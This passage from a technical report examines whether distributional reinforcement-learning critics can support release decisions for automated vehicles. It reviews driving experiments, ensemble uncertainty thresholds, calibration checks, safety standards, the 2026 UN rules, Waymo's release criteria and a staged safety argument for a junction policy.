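Lowering α after training would take less computation, but Hoel and colleagues show that it can lead to bad choices. In a version of their example with invented numbers, a vehicle can stop for a return of 0 or continue to a second state. There it can take a certain return of 1 or a gamble that returns 5 or −1 with equal probability. If the critic was trained on means, its prediction for continuing is based on the gamble, which has a mean of 2. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of continuing is therefore −1, and the vehicle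 stops for 0. If the critic had been trained at α = 0.5, its prediction would have been based on the certain return of 1, and the vehicle would have continued. A predicted distribution depends on the future choices assumed in training, which may differ from the choices the vehicle will make.

### Driving experiments from 2019 to 2024

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a quantile critic in the CARLA simulator. The car had seven possible actions and had to reach a goal in a small town. Any infraction subtracted 1 point, and progress earned a small reward. They then used the same critic to drive 1,000 episodes choosing actions by the predicted mean and 1,000 choosing by the predicted 10% quantile.

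| | By mean | By 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 98.66 km | 104.69 km |
| Distance per entry into the opposite lane | 1.35 km | 4.55 km |
| Distance per collision with a static object | 3.54 km | no collisions |
| Distance per collision with a pedestrian | 16.41 km | 52.33 km |
| Distance per collision with a car | 1.53 km | 0.70 km |
| Average impact with a car | 1,079 | 497 |

Most measures improved under the cautious rule, but collisions with cars became more than twice as frequent. Dividing the distances gives about 150 car collisions for the cautious rule and 64 for the mean, and total collisions rose from about 98 to 152. The impacts with cars were less than half as severe, and the total recorded impact per kilometre fell by about 16%. Which rule is safer depends on how an assessor weighs many light collisions against fewer heavy ones. The pedestrian result is based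 on only two collisions under the cautious rule and six under the mean. If the two rules were equally dangerous to pedestrians, eight collisions would split at least this favourably for the cautious rule about 13% of the time.

Kamran and colleagues combined an IQN with a safety verifier for merging and crossing at junctions with blocked views. Before each action, the verifier assumes a worst case in which a car is travelling at top speed just out of sight, visible cars are closer and faster than measured, and a car ahead brakes hard. It accepts the action only if the vehicle could still stop before the conflict zone or clear it in time. Otherwise, the vehicle performs an emergency manoeuvre. In training, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 each time the verifier intervened.

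The policy was trained with α drawn at random for each episode, and α was chosen at run time. With accurate sensors and mostly uncooperative drivers, the fastest setting crossed in 9.8 seconds, compared with 20.0 for a policy with an ordinary critic and 7.7 for a rule-based driver. Its emergency interventions, measured by squared jerk per episode, were 25, compared with 11 for the policy with the ordinary critic and 84 for the rule-based driver. With sensor errors twice as large as in training, the fastest setting still needed less than half as much intervention as the rule-based driver.

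No policy crashed in Kamran and colleagues' 30 test scenarios, which they credit to the verifier. The experiment therefore shows that a distributional critic can make a verified vehicle faster and smoother, but not that it prevents crashes. The verifier also prevented every collision in training, so the critic's predictions describe how often the verifier will intervene and contain no information about collisions.

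In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) addressed crashes during training while teaching a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. They used an ensemble of categorical critics, each starting from different random weights. The training algorithm pools the critics' predictions into one distribution and trains the policy on that distribution's CVaR. It also caps the car's speed at first and raises the cap as the predicted risk of driving faster falls.

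Pooling the critics' distributions makes the policy respond more strongly when a single critic predicts a crash. Suppose one of five critics predicts a 20% chance of a crash at −1000 and the other four predict a certain return of 8. At α = 0.05, the average of the five CVaRs is about −194. The pooled distribution has a 4% chance of a crash, and its CVaR is about −798. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the individual CVaRs. In a simulated rollover they examined, shortly before the failure, only one critic predicted it.

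The real car crashed or rolled over twice during training, compared with four times for a standard algorithm, and lapped the course in 5.2 seconds instead of 5.9. Two failures against four are too few to prove much, but the simulations had five runs of 250,000 steps for each method. On flat ground, average failures fell from 287 to 69 and the final speed rose from 5.87 to 6.81 m/s. When the researchers removed the parts that handle epistemic uncertainty, failures rose to 122. These counts cover all of training, so they are not crash rates for the finished policy. Stachowicz and Levine also say their method does not replace the safety constraint a full-size vehicle would need.

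### Two spreads and a fallback

The spread of returns that a single critic predicts reflects both randomness in the traffic and the critic's own errors. Mavrin and colleagues demonstrated this with data that always had the same value. A partly trained quantile estimator still predicted a spread of outcomes, all of it caused by incomplete learning. When the data varied randomly, the two sources of spread were hard to tell apart.

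The Ensemble Quantile Networks method of Hoel and colleagues separates randomness in the return from uncertainty due to limited training data. It trains ten implicit quantile networks (IQNs), and each stores a new experience with probability one half, so the ten learn from different data. Each network also adds the random output of a second, untrained network to its own. Training cancels out this random part in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it remains and the ten predictions disagree.

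The vehicle accepts the proposed action only if two variances are both below their limits:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\tau}\big(E_k[Z_{k,\tau}]\big)<\sigma_a^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{k}\big(E_{\tau}[Z_{k,\tau}]\big)<\sigma_e^2 .$$

Here k indexes the networks and τ the quantile levels. The first variance measures the spread of returns after averaging over the networks, and represents randomness in the traffic. The second measures how much the networks' mean returns differ, and represents uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

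Suppose two networks both predict a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The average variance within their predicted distributions is 36, and the variance between their mean predictions is 0. If one network instead predicts a certain 10 and the other a certain −10, the variance within is 0 and the variance between is 100. A limit on only one of these variances would miss one of the two cases.

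When either variance exceeds its limit, the backup policy described earlier takes over if the truck still has time to brake. Otherwise, the truck carries out the network's proposed action, because stopping in the middle of the junction could be worse.

The next table gives the results in dense traffic of the kind used in training. Each row averages the results of five trained ensembles, all tested on the same 1,000 episodes.

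| Limit σ_a | Limit σ_e | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Adding the limit on disagreement removed the last recorded collisions and added 1.7 seconds, whereas tightening the other limit until they disappeared added almost 24. This may be because some dangerous situations are rare in training, so the networks still disagree about them, as Hoel and colleagues suggest when discussing a simpler ensemble. Even so, 1,000 episodes without a crash show only, with 95% confidence, that one ensemble crashes at most about once in 330 crossings.

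The test outside the training conditions used faster crossing cars. The truck started near the junction with a clear view, so that hidden traffic would not affect the result. A strict enough limit on disagreement stopped collisions from rising with the cars' speed, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck kept waiting. In one case, with a car approaching at 23 m/s, the simpler ensemble crossed in front of the car and crashed when it had no limit, but waited when it had one.

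High speed is a favourable test for this method because the networks receive each car's speed as an input and can produce unusual outputs when that speed is unusual. If the sensors miss a car entirely, the inputs still look normal, so the networks may all give the same wrong answer.

Hoel and colleagues also note that detection fails if the ensemble is too small or its random parts are too weak. They add that σ_a and σ_e depend on the scale of the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would require limits on them ten times as large. They regard formal safety guarantees for learned policies as an open question and expect real vehicles to need a separate safety layer.

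### Thresholds that adapt while driving

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, object to switching at fixed thresholds, arguing that these depend on the scenario and on values chosen by hand. One method in their comparison switches to a recovery policy at a fixed threshold, and it got stuck in 47.3% of episodes in dense traffic.

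Their alternative adjusts a safety filter continuously. The filter uses a control barrier function h, a measure of the margin between the vehicle and an obstacle. At each step it makes the smallest change to the proposed steering and acceleration that satisfies

$$\Delta h+\hat w+\delta(\sigma)+\lambda h\ge 0 .$$

Δh is the predicted change in the margin, λh is how much the margin may shrink, and ŵ is a learned correction for errors in the vehicle model. The term δ depends on σ, the uncertainty of five critics with 32 quantile levels each. δ loosens the filter when σ is below its 95th percentile and tightens it above that, twice as steeply past the 97.5th percentile.

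Tests of the framework used simulated junctions without traffic lights and included left turns across traffic denser than in training. An episode counts as a violation if it ends in a collision or a broken traffic rule, and as frozen if it runs out of time because the car makes too little progress.

| Version, dense left turns | Success | Violations | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm without safety measures | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
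| Critic ensemble with CVaR, no filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Filter with fixed strictness | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Full framework | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The adaptive filter kept the car from freezing, but the fixed filter had fewer violations. Li and colleagues describe the adaptive filter as a formal safety boundary, yet one in 13 dense left turns still ended in a violation. The filter assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and it deliberately reduces its margin whenever the critics' uncertainty seems low. If uncertainty on the road follows the distribution used to set the percentiles, the filter is looser than its nominal setting on about 95% of decisions.

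The uncertainty measure can also miss a likely crash. Li and colleagues estimate the randomness in traffic from the variance of the worst 25% of returns. If an action has a 30% chance of a crash and every crash has the same return, the worst 25% are all crashes and their variance is zero. The action's low CVaR should steer the policy away from it, but the filter could loosen if the policy chose it anyway.

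The researchers also note that the filter uses only the current state and action, so its corrections can depart abruptly from the policy's output. They add that braking and steering limits may leave no action that satisfies the constraint. They plan tests with more varied road users.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, replace a fixed CVaR level with varying weights on the predicted quantiles. During training, their algorithm chooses actions using random weights, and the randomness decreases over time. At run time, it scores each action by the lowest weighted mean of its quantiles, across all weightings close enough to equal. They tested it on simulated boats and drones, so the results apply to driving only by analogy.

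In the hardest boat task, with eight hidden vortices and ten obstacles, the method reached the goal in 86.7% of episodes, compared with 73.3% for a standard IQN that used the mean. The drone reached its goal in 84.3% of episodes, compared with 70.2% for an IQN at its best fixed CVaR level, but it also collided slightly more often (7.0% of episodes versus 6.2%).

For an assessor, the most useful result is that plain CVaR made the boat fail more often in the easiest task. Zhang and colleagues took the standard IQN, trained on the mean, and chose actions by its CVaR at α = 0.25. Success fell from 92.7% to 30.7%, and most of the failures were collisions, which include leaving the permitted area. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to discarding three quarters of the distribution. Another possible explanation, based on Hoel and colleagues' objection to lowering α after training, is that the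 critic had learned the returns of a policy that chose actions by the mean.

The new rule, Robust Preference, is also far less cautious than its name suggests. Taking the worst mean over nearby weightings is equivalent to computing an entropic value at risk, and the setting used for the boat corresponds to α ≈ 0.995. This setting lowers an action's score by roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of its returns. That such a mild correction worked suggests that these critics' extreme lower quantiles were not accurate enough to use for choosing actions.

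### Why the prediction is weak evidence for release

To judge a whole policy with a critic, an assessor would sample many starting states from the scenario distribution, pool the return distributions the critic predicts for them, and compute the statistic from the pool. Averaging the CVaRs of the separate states would give a different number, as it did for the ensemble above. The calculation is fast enough to repeat for millions of states, but using more states reduces only the sampling error and doesn't correct the critic's own errors.

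**Bootstrapped errors.** The critic learns from its own predictions, so an error about the last second before a junction spreads to every earlier state. If each update leaves an error of size e in the mean, the total can reach e/(1 − γ), which is 20e at a discount factor of 0.95 and 100e at 0.99. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this type for an idealised version of their method. With K quantile levels and returns in a range of width D, the long-run error in the mean is at most

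$$\frac{\gamma D}{K(1-\gamma)} .$$

With 64 levels and the truck's rewards and discount factor, D is 400 and the bound is about 119 points, whereas a successful crossing earns 10. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

Training produces few crashes once the policy drives well. Hoel and colleagues trained for three million one-second steps, or about 125,000 crossings at 24 seconds each. A policy as safe as the invented policy A would crash 12 or 13 times in those crossings. The algorithm draws its examples from a memory of the latest 500,000 steps, which would contain about two of those crashes. At the limit of one injury in 4.2 million crossings, the expected number of injuries in all of training is 0.03. More crashes happen early in training, but a clumsier policy causes them, and they may be unlike the crashes that still happen after the policy improves.

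A critic that predicts only a few quantiles of the return can miss rare crashes. With 32 equally spaced levels, the lowest is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Policy B crashes on 0.1% of crossings, so even a perfectly trained critic would predict a return of 9 at every level and a CVaR of 9 at α = 0.05, whereas the true CVaR is −11.2. The critic would need at least 500 levels to register B's crashes, 5,000 to register A's, and about 2.1 million to register an injury that occurs once in 4.2 million crossings.

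An IQN accepts any level τ, but it is not necessarily accurate at tiny ones. The truck's network receives τ through 64 cosines, and even the fastest changes only from 1 to 0.9998 between τ = 0 and τ = 0.0001. The network would have to turn that difference into a drop of about 1,000 points. A categorical critic is better suited to rare crashes because it can give the crash return its own small probability, but it still needs enough crashes to learn that probability.

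A critic trained on discounted returns gives late crashes little weight, so the assessor cannot tell from its prediction whether to expect a crash late in the episode or a milder event now. A developer can train a separate critic on the undiscounted harm cost. Late crashes then count as much as early ones, but there is no longer a discount factor below 1 to shrink the bootstrapped errors at each step.

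Hoel and colleagues added the variance limits and the fallback after training, so their networks predict returns for a policy that lacks both. A release test has to judge the truck with both in place. The fallback might prevent crashes that the critic predicts, or cause rear-end collisions that the critic doesn't predict.

The truck has no separate policy network and takes the action that its critics score highest. If the critics overrate a dangerous action, the truck will choose it, and the same critics' predicted returns will make the choice look safe. Training a separate policy network on the critic's output doesn't solve this, because the training also favours actions that the critic overrates. A critic that gets its inputs from the vehicle's own perception also misses whatever the perception misses. Ensembles help when their members' predictions differ, but all ten members can share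 an error if they learned from the same simulator.

### Checking a critic on held-out rollouts

Developers can reply that these faults are measurable. A critic is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 5% happen about 5% of the time, and fresh rollouts can test this. The published results above measure only how well vehicles drove with their critics, and a vehicle can drive well with a badly calibrated critic as long as the critic ranks the actions correctly.

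The check could run as follows:

1. Freeze the critic and the complete policy, including the run-time limits and the fallback.
2. Draw new episodes from the scenario distribution of the release test, none of them used in training or for setting the limits.
3. Record one prediction per episode, at its start. Predictions from later steps of the same episode are not independent of it.
4. Score each finished episode in the same units as the prediction, using the simulator's record of what happened instead of the vehicle's perception.
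5. Compare predicted and observed frequencies for several quantiles and for each level of harm, both overall and within groups such as hidden cars, rain and high speeds.
6. Reject the critic if the differences exceed limits fixed beforehand.

If returns vary continuously, about 100 of 2,000 episodes should return less than the predicted 5% quantile. If more than 116 do, the critic is probably too optimistic, since this would happen less than 5% of the time with a calibrated critic. The groups matter because errors can cancel across them. A critic that gives every crossing the same crash probability may be right on average and still be far too optimistic about crossings with fast cars.

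This check can expose bootstrapping errors, because the returns of finished episodes are measured without bootstrapping. It can also reveal the effect of a fallback that was missing in training. Scoring the same episodes by undiscounted harm shows how much harm discounting hides. The check reveals shared blind spots only if the new episodes contain the situations the critic gets wrong, so it can miss a fault in the simulator.

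Rare crashes remain the main obstacle to checking the critic. The 100 episodes below the 5% quantile may all be slow crossings, so a critic can pass at that level and still be wrong about every crash. Suppose it predicts one crash in 10,000 crossings and the true rate is three times as high. An assessor who runs 10,000 rollouts would expect one crash if the critic were accurate, and might reject the critic at four or more. This rule would reject an accurate critic about 2% of the time and the inaccurate one only about 35% of the time.

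To confirm a prediction that at most one crossing in 5,000 ends in a crash, the assessor needs about 15,000 crash-free rollouts. With those rollouts, the assessor could pass the policy by counting crashes, without a critic. Checking calibration at ordinary quantiles takes far fewer rollouts, but applying the result to crashes requires an assumption that the check has not tested.

Using the critic's prediction as a second score that takes little compute, as Luo and colleagues used simulated scores to support road tests, would save few rollouts when crashes are rare. The saving depends on the correlation between the prediction and the rollout's score, which is low for rare crashes even with a perfect critic. In the earlier example, a fast car is hidden behind the building on one crossing in 1,000, and the policy crashes on 1% of those crossings. A critic that correctly identified every crossing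 with a hidden car would reduce the variance of the estimated crash rate by only about 1%.

The critic reduces the number of rollouts far more when the assessor uses it to choose which situations to simulate. In that example, running the fast-car crossings 500 times as often as they occur cut the number of rollouts by a factor of about 500. The assessor can sample starting situations more often when the critic predicts a high risk, and correct each result by its importance weight. The estimate is then correct on average even if the critic is wrong, provided that every situation can still be selected. Situations that the critic rates as safe still need a substantial share of the runs, because a crash there has a large weight and is one that the critic failed to predict.

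## How the test compares with standard safety assurance

Before approving an automated vehicle, regulators and developers expect the manufacturer to argue from many kinds of evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. A passed threshold test can be one part of that evidence. It is a good measure of how often the driving policy hurts people in the traffic the assessor sampled. The manufacturer needs other evidence to cover computer faults, hacking, traffic offences and situations that nobody thought to simulate.

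### What the standards require

Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

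ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun or a person misusing the system in a foreseeable way. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, including unknown ones, and show that the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion. A test on returns fits mainly under this standard because it measures how a working policy drives.

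UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product and lists the topics that the case must address. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators to monitor after release, but it sets no minimum driving performance.

Two newer ISO documents deal with learned components and automated driving more directly. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends the first two standards to artificial intelligence in vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the learned component, justify its data, test it and write an assurance argument for it. The 2025 specification *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* covers the design and validation of the complete system and includes a clause on defining risk acceptance criteria.

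An assessor could use a harm threshold under any of these documents, but none of them supplies the number.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They share a technical basis but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185, made under a 1958 agreement, binds the parties that apply it, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation, made under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, is a template. Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

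Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to enter into force in about a month, while the lawyer Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* on 7 July that nobody had confirmed the timing. An official notice from the United Nations (2026), sent on 30 July 2026, sets the timetable for Regulation No. 185. Countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation is adopted and enters into force the same day. This can happen no earlier than about the end of January 2027, so the regulation was not yet in force in October 2026. A country that objects, or announces that it will not apply the regulation on that date, is not bound by it.

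The global technical regulation takes effect country by country. In January, NHTSA (2026), the American road safety agency, asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US position. As of May, the United States still had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. China's representative told a UN working party in January about a national regulation that is based on the draft but has additional and more detailed provisions.

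Both sets of rules give manufacturers four main duties:

- They run a safety management system, which is a set of company processes for finding and reducing risks from design through to the end of service. Auditors check it.
- They write a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews it, depending on the country.
- They test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible.
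- They monitor the vehicles in service and report serious safety events.

The credibility of a simulation matters most when a test relies on millions of simulated rollouts. A June proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. The 2022 European regulation (EUR-Lex) already gives authorities criteria for assessing results from virtual tools.

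The required level of safety is that of a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users, but the rules do not express this as a single number. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft has no single "bright-line" performance metric. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

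Manufacturers therefore have to say what "competent and careful" means for their system. The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them use a reference driver, required behaviours or a combination, and favours none of these approaches. If they use data on human drivers, they have to select and interpret it appropriately. A harm threshold derived from human crash rates would seem to fit this wording, as long as the manufacturer explains it. The guidance is not final, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption.

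The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The rules leave so much to the manufacturer's own argument that their strictness will depend on how closely the authorities examine safety cases.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews for each release to decide whether the new software may drive without a human.

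| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have passed their tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and injuries in conflicts that other road users start |
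| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of, and performance in, situations that could cause serious injuries |
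| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Gaps in the requirements, and whether teams close them on time |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service |

Several of these criteria concern the company's work rather than the vehicle's driving. For instance, a return distribution contains no information about whether engineers have finished a hazard analysis. The criterion on impeded progress, however, closely resembles the separate progress score that an assessor needs alongside a harm score.

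Collision avoidance testing puts the software into simulated conflicts that someone else starts, such as a car turning across its path. The reviewers compare the result with a behavioural benchmark, which at Waymo is a model of the unimpaired, attentive driver mentioned earlier. They rate the software as better than, equal to or worse than the model in each scenario, based on whether a crash happens and how likely it is to injure someone. Waymo then grades the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score.

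Within a group, good results can offset bad ones. Suppose a group has 20 conflicts, and the software does better than the model driver in six, equally well in twelve and worse in two. If every conflict had the same weight, the net result would be four in the software's favour, and the group could pass despite the two bad results. But a good score in one group cannot make up for failing another. The test leaves out conflicts that the automated vehicle starts itself.

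Predicted collision risk includes those conflicts. It is a crash rate per million miles at each level of severity, which the reviewers compare with an adjusted human rate. Because serious crashes are rare, Waymo combines observed collisions with simulated ones. It runs the simulations by changing some detail of a real event, such as a near collision, to estimate what would have happened.

An invented example shows how much such a rate can depend on the simulation. Suppose two million miles of driving contain one injury crash, which the new software would not have prevented, and 40 near collisions. Engineers rerun each near collision many times with small changes, and 5% of the reruns end in an injury. The predicted rate is then

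$$\frac{1+40\times 0.05}{2\ \text{million miles}}=1.5\ \text{per million miles},$$

compared with a human rate of 3.77. Two-thirds of the prediction comes from the reruns. If the correct share were 15%, the rate would be 3.5, and the advantage over human drivers would almost disappear.

In Favarò and colleagues' approach, reviewers consider the rate along with how confident they are in the difference from human drivers, whether the new release performs worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of interaction. Some of the data come from earlier software that still behaves similarly enough to be relevant. This reduces the new driving needed, but it raises the problem of judging a new policy partly from an old one's logs.

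The paper gives no targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must agree on which measures to use before they agree on minimum values. They cite other Waymo publications on how the company sets some of its targets. Outsiders can therefore learn from this paper what Waymo examines, but not how good a release has to be.

Waymo does not add the criteria up either. Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total of risks from different sources "not currently achievable". Experts report on each criterion to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

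This position is reasonable for the total, because nobody has a credible way to add the risk of a hack to the risk of a misjudged gap. But it doesn't explain why there are no individual targets. Waymo already compares a number for predicted collision risk with another number, and it could publish the required margin without calculating a total.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | Threshold on a return or harm distribution | Standards, UN rules and Waymo's criteria |
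|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The score of each episode | Driving, engineering work and company processes |
| Source of the threshold | A benchmark converted into a limit per episode | Set by the manufacturer and, under the UN rules, reviewed by an authority or assessor |
| Averaging across scenarios | Possible unless scenarios have their own limits | Possible within Waymo's groups, but reviewers can stop a release over one event |
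| Hardware faults | Only those included in the rollouts | Hazard analysis and failure-rate targets |
| Cybersecurity | No | Separate analysis |
| Traffic rules | Only if the score counts violations | Separate requirements and tests |
| Misuse | Only if the rollouts include it | Hazard analysis and design safeguards |
| Unknown scenarios | No | Active search before release and monitoring after it |

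The most serious weakness of the threshold test is that it averages risk over all trips. Suppose a policy handles children near school buses badly. It meets this situation on one trip in 2,000 and injures a child in one of every 1,000 such encounters. That adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per trip, only about 5% of the limit of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ calculated earlier for 5-mile trips. The policy could even meet a separate limit for pedestrians, which would be about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ because pedestrian crashes make up about 9% of human drivers' injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. A human reviewer who saw the simulated crashes would very likely stop the release. The assessor can get the same result by adding Myers and Saigol's zero budget for collisions with people who are behaving reasonably.

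Hardware faults need a different method because ordinary rollouts would almost never contain one. A 5-mile trip at 20 miles per hour takes a quarter of an hour, so a component that fails 10⁻⁸ times per hour would fail on one trip in 400 million. Engineers can instead calculate the fault's frequency from component data, then force the fault in a few thousand rollouts to measure how the policy responds.

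An attacker doesn't choose moments at random, so no traffic distribution can give the probability of an attack. Waymo's reviewers look at how difficult an attack would be and what it could achieve, and they consider the likely attackers when they have information about them. A harm score also misses offences that hurt nobody. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction has a harm score of zero, so the assessor has to count the offence separately. Inside Global Tech gives disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. The manufacturer has to show that such a safeguard works before the probability of misuse matters.

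Unknown scenarios are difficult for everyone. Waymo's reviewers look at how quickly engineers are still finding new situations with a high potential for injury. The Good-Turing estimate, a simple statistical method, can help interpret that rate. If engineers have recorded 1,000 dangerous events, and ten types of event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 10/1,000, or 1%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't indicate how severe the new type will be.

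### For and against a single test

The best argument for a single distributional test is that other people can check it. The scenario distribution, the harm weights, the limit and the error probability are written down before the first rollout. A second assessor who repeats the test with new random seeds should usually reach the same verdict, unless the policy's risk is close to the limit. A safety board's decision is much harder to repeat, especially when the targets are secret.

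The test also makes versions comparable. If version 12 causes twice as much harm as version 11 under the same conditions, the results show it, and better paperwork cannot compensate for it. Waymo similarly produces an informative report on measures that engineers can compute often and compare between releases, though Favarò and colleagues stress that these measures are not a cost function for formal optimisation.

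One objection to the test is that developers will train towards a single number once it decides releases. As with the NAVSIM benchmark, the risk is that the score improves without the driving getting better. New scenarios make it harder to pass by memorising the test, but they don't fix flaws in the scoring rule, which is the same for every scenario.

A precise number can also give a false impression of certainty. The 5% error probability covers only sampling error in the rollouts, not mistakes in the traffic model, the injury model or the human benchmark. According to Gardner, no single validation method is sufficient under the UN rules, and Waymo takes the same view of its own criteria.

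The objections rule out using the test as the only basis for release, but it could still serve as a required check. A policy that failed would not go on the road, however strong the other evidence for it, so the test would keep its main advantage of setting a limit that nobody can negotiate. A policy that passed would go on to the other reviews, and reviewers could still stop its release for reasons that the score does not capture.

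None of Waymo's twelve criteria is a threshold on a return distribution, and published accounts of the UN and EU rules describe no such threshold either. No regulator or developer in the documents checked accepts a return threshold as sufficient for release, but the check covered only a few prominent documents, and many companies keep their release tests private. The most similar criteria are limits on crash or injury rates by severity, which Waymo and BMW both use. An assessor who scores harm instead of the training reward computes nearly the same quantity as these rates.

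### A safety argument for the junction policy

A safety case has to connect the test result to the road. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, propose a method for doing this called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method from the University of York for components trained by supervised learning, that is, on examples with known correct answers. The work goes through six stages, and each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

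1. Scoping describes the system and its environment, and gives the learned component its safety requirements.
2. The engineers translate these into requirements that they can build and test.
3. They plan the training, the internal tests and a separate verification, and they justify the simulator.
4. They train candidate policies, keep a log that includes the reward function, and choose one candidate.
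5. An independent team verifies the chosen policy. The developers don't see its plan in advance.
6. The team integrates the policy into the vehicle, tests operational scenarios and records erroneous behaviour.

If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. Imrie and colleagues want verification to go beyond the reward function, because a policy can earn a high reward by behaving in ways nobody wanted. A risk threshold meets this requirement if it is applied to a harm score instead of the training return.

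The demonstration uses a simulated delivery robot with two driven wheels. The robot has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
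| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The robot met all three requirements in random trials but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the planning stage. Targeted tests helped here because the difficult starts were too rare in the random trials to change the averages much.

The example also shows where a statistical test would strengthen the method. With 304 successes in 500 trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 57%, so even the random trials do not establish 60%. The second requirement limits the robot to 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the table gives averages, and a robot with an average of 15.5 could exceed 20 on many missions. The probability of exceeding 20 steps would be a more direct measure of compliance.

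Even formal verification needs checking. Imrie and colleagues also verified the robot with a mathematical model, but the printed formulas mix up the codes for arriving and colliding. Taken literally, they require a collision on at least 60% of missions, though the reported results make the intended meaning clear.

The argument for a policy at the blind junction can follow the same six stages. Policy A crashes far too often to meet the limit derived from human drivers, so suppose a developer has trained a safer policy, C. The main claim is that, within its operational design domain, policy C injures someone on at most one blind-junction crossing in 4.2 million.

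| Stage | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The injury limit is tolerable | Human crash rates, a safety factor of 2 and a share for blind junctions | People crash less at these junctions than assumed |
| Requirements | The limit holds if C fails to give way in at most one in 8,500 dangerous encounters | Traffic data, crash simulations and injury statistics | Fast cars make failures, crashes and injuries more likely together |
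| Data and planning | The simulated encounters resemble real ones | Measured speeds, sight lines and sensor delays | The simulator leaves out cyclists, or the developers trained on the test scenes |
| Learning | The tested policy is the one that will drive | Frozen weights and a record of every change | Someone changes the software after the test |
| Verification | C meets the limit on failures to give way | Independent simulated encounters without a failure | The rollouts are not independent, or the developer hides earlier attempts |
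| Deployment | C drives on the road as it did in simulation | Track tests with hidden cars and monitored driving | The real brakes respond later, or the fallback behaves differently |

Showing that the failure rate is at most one in 8,500, with a 5% probability of error, takes about 25,400 encounters without a failure. The argument also relies on estimates of the three other probabilities in the chain from encounter to injury, and those can be wrong too. To keep the total error probability at 5%, the assessor can allow 1.25% for each of the four estimates and use upper bounds for the other three. The test then needs about 37,200 encounters without a failure.

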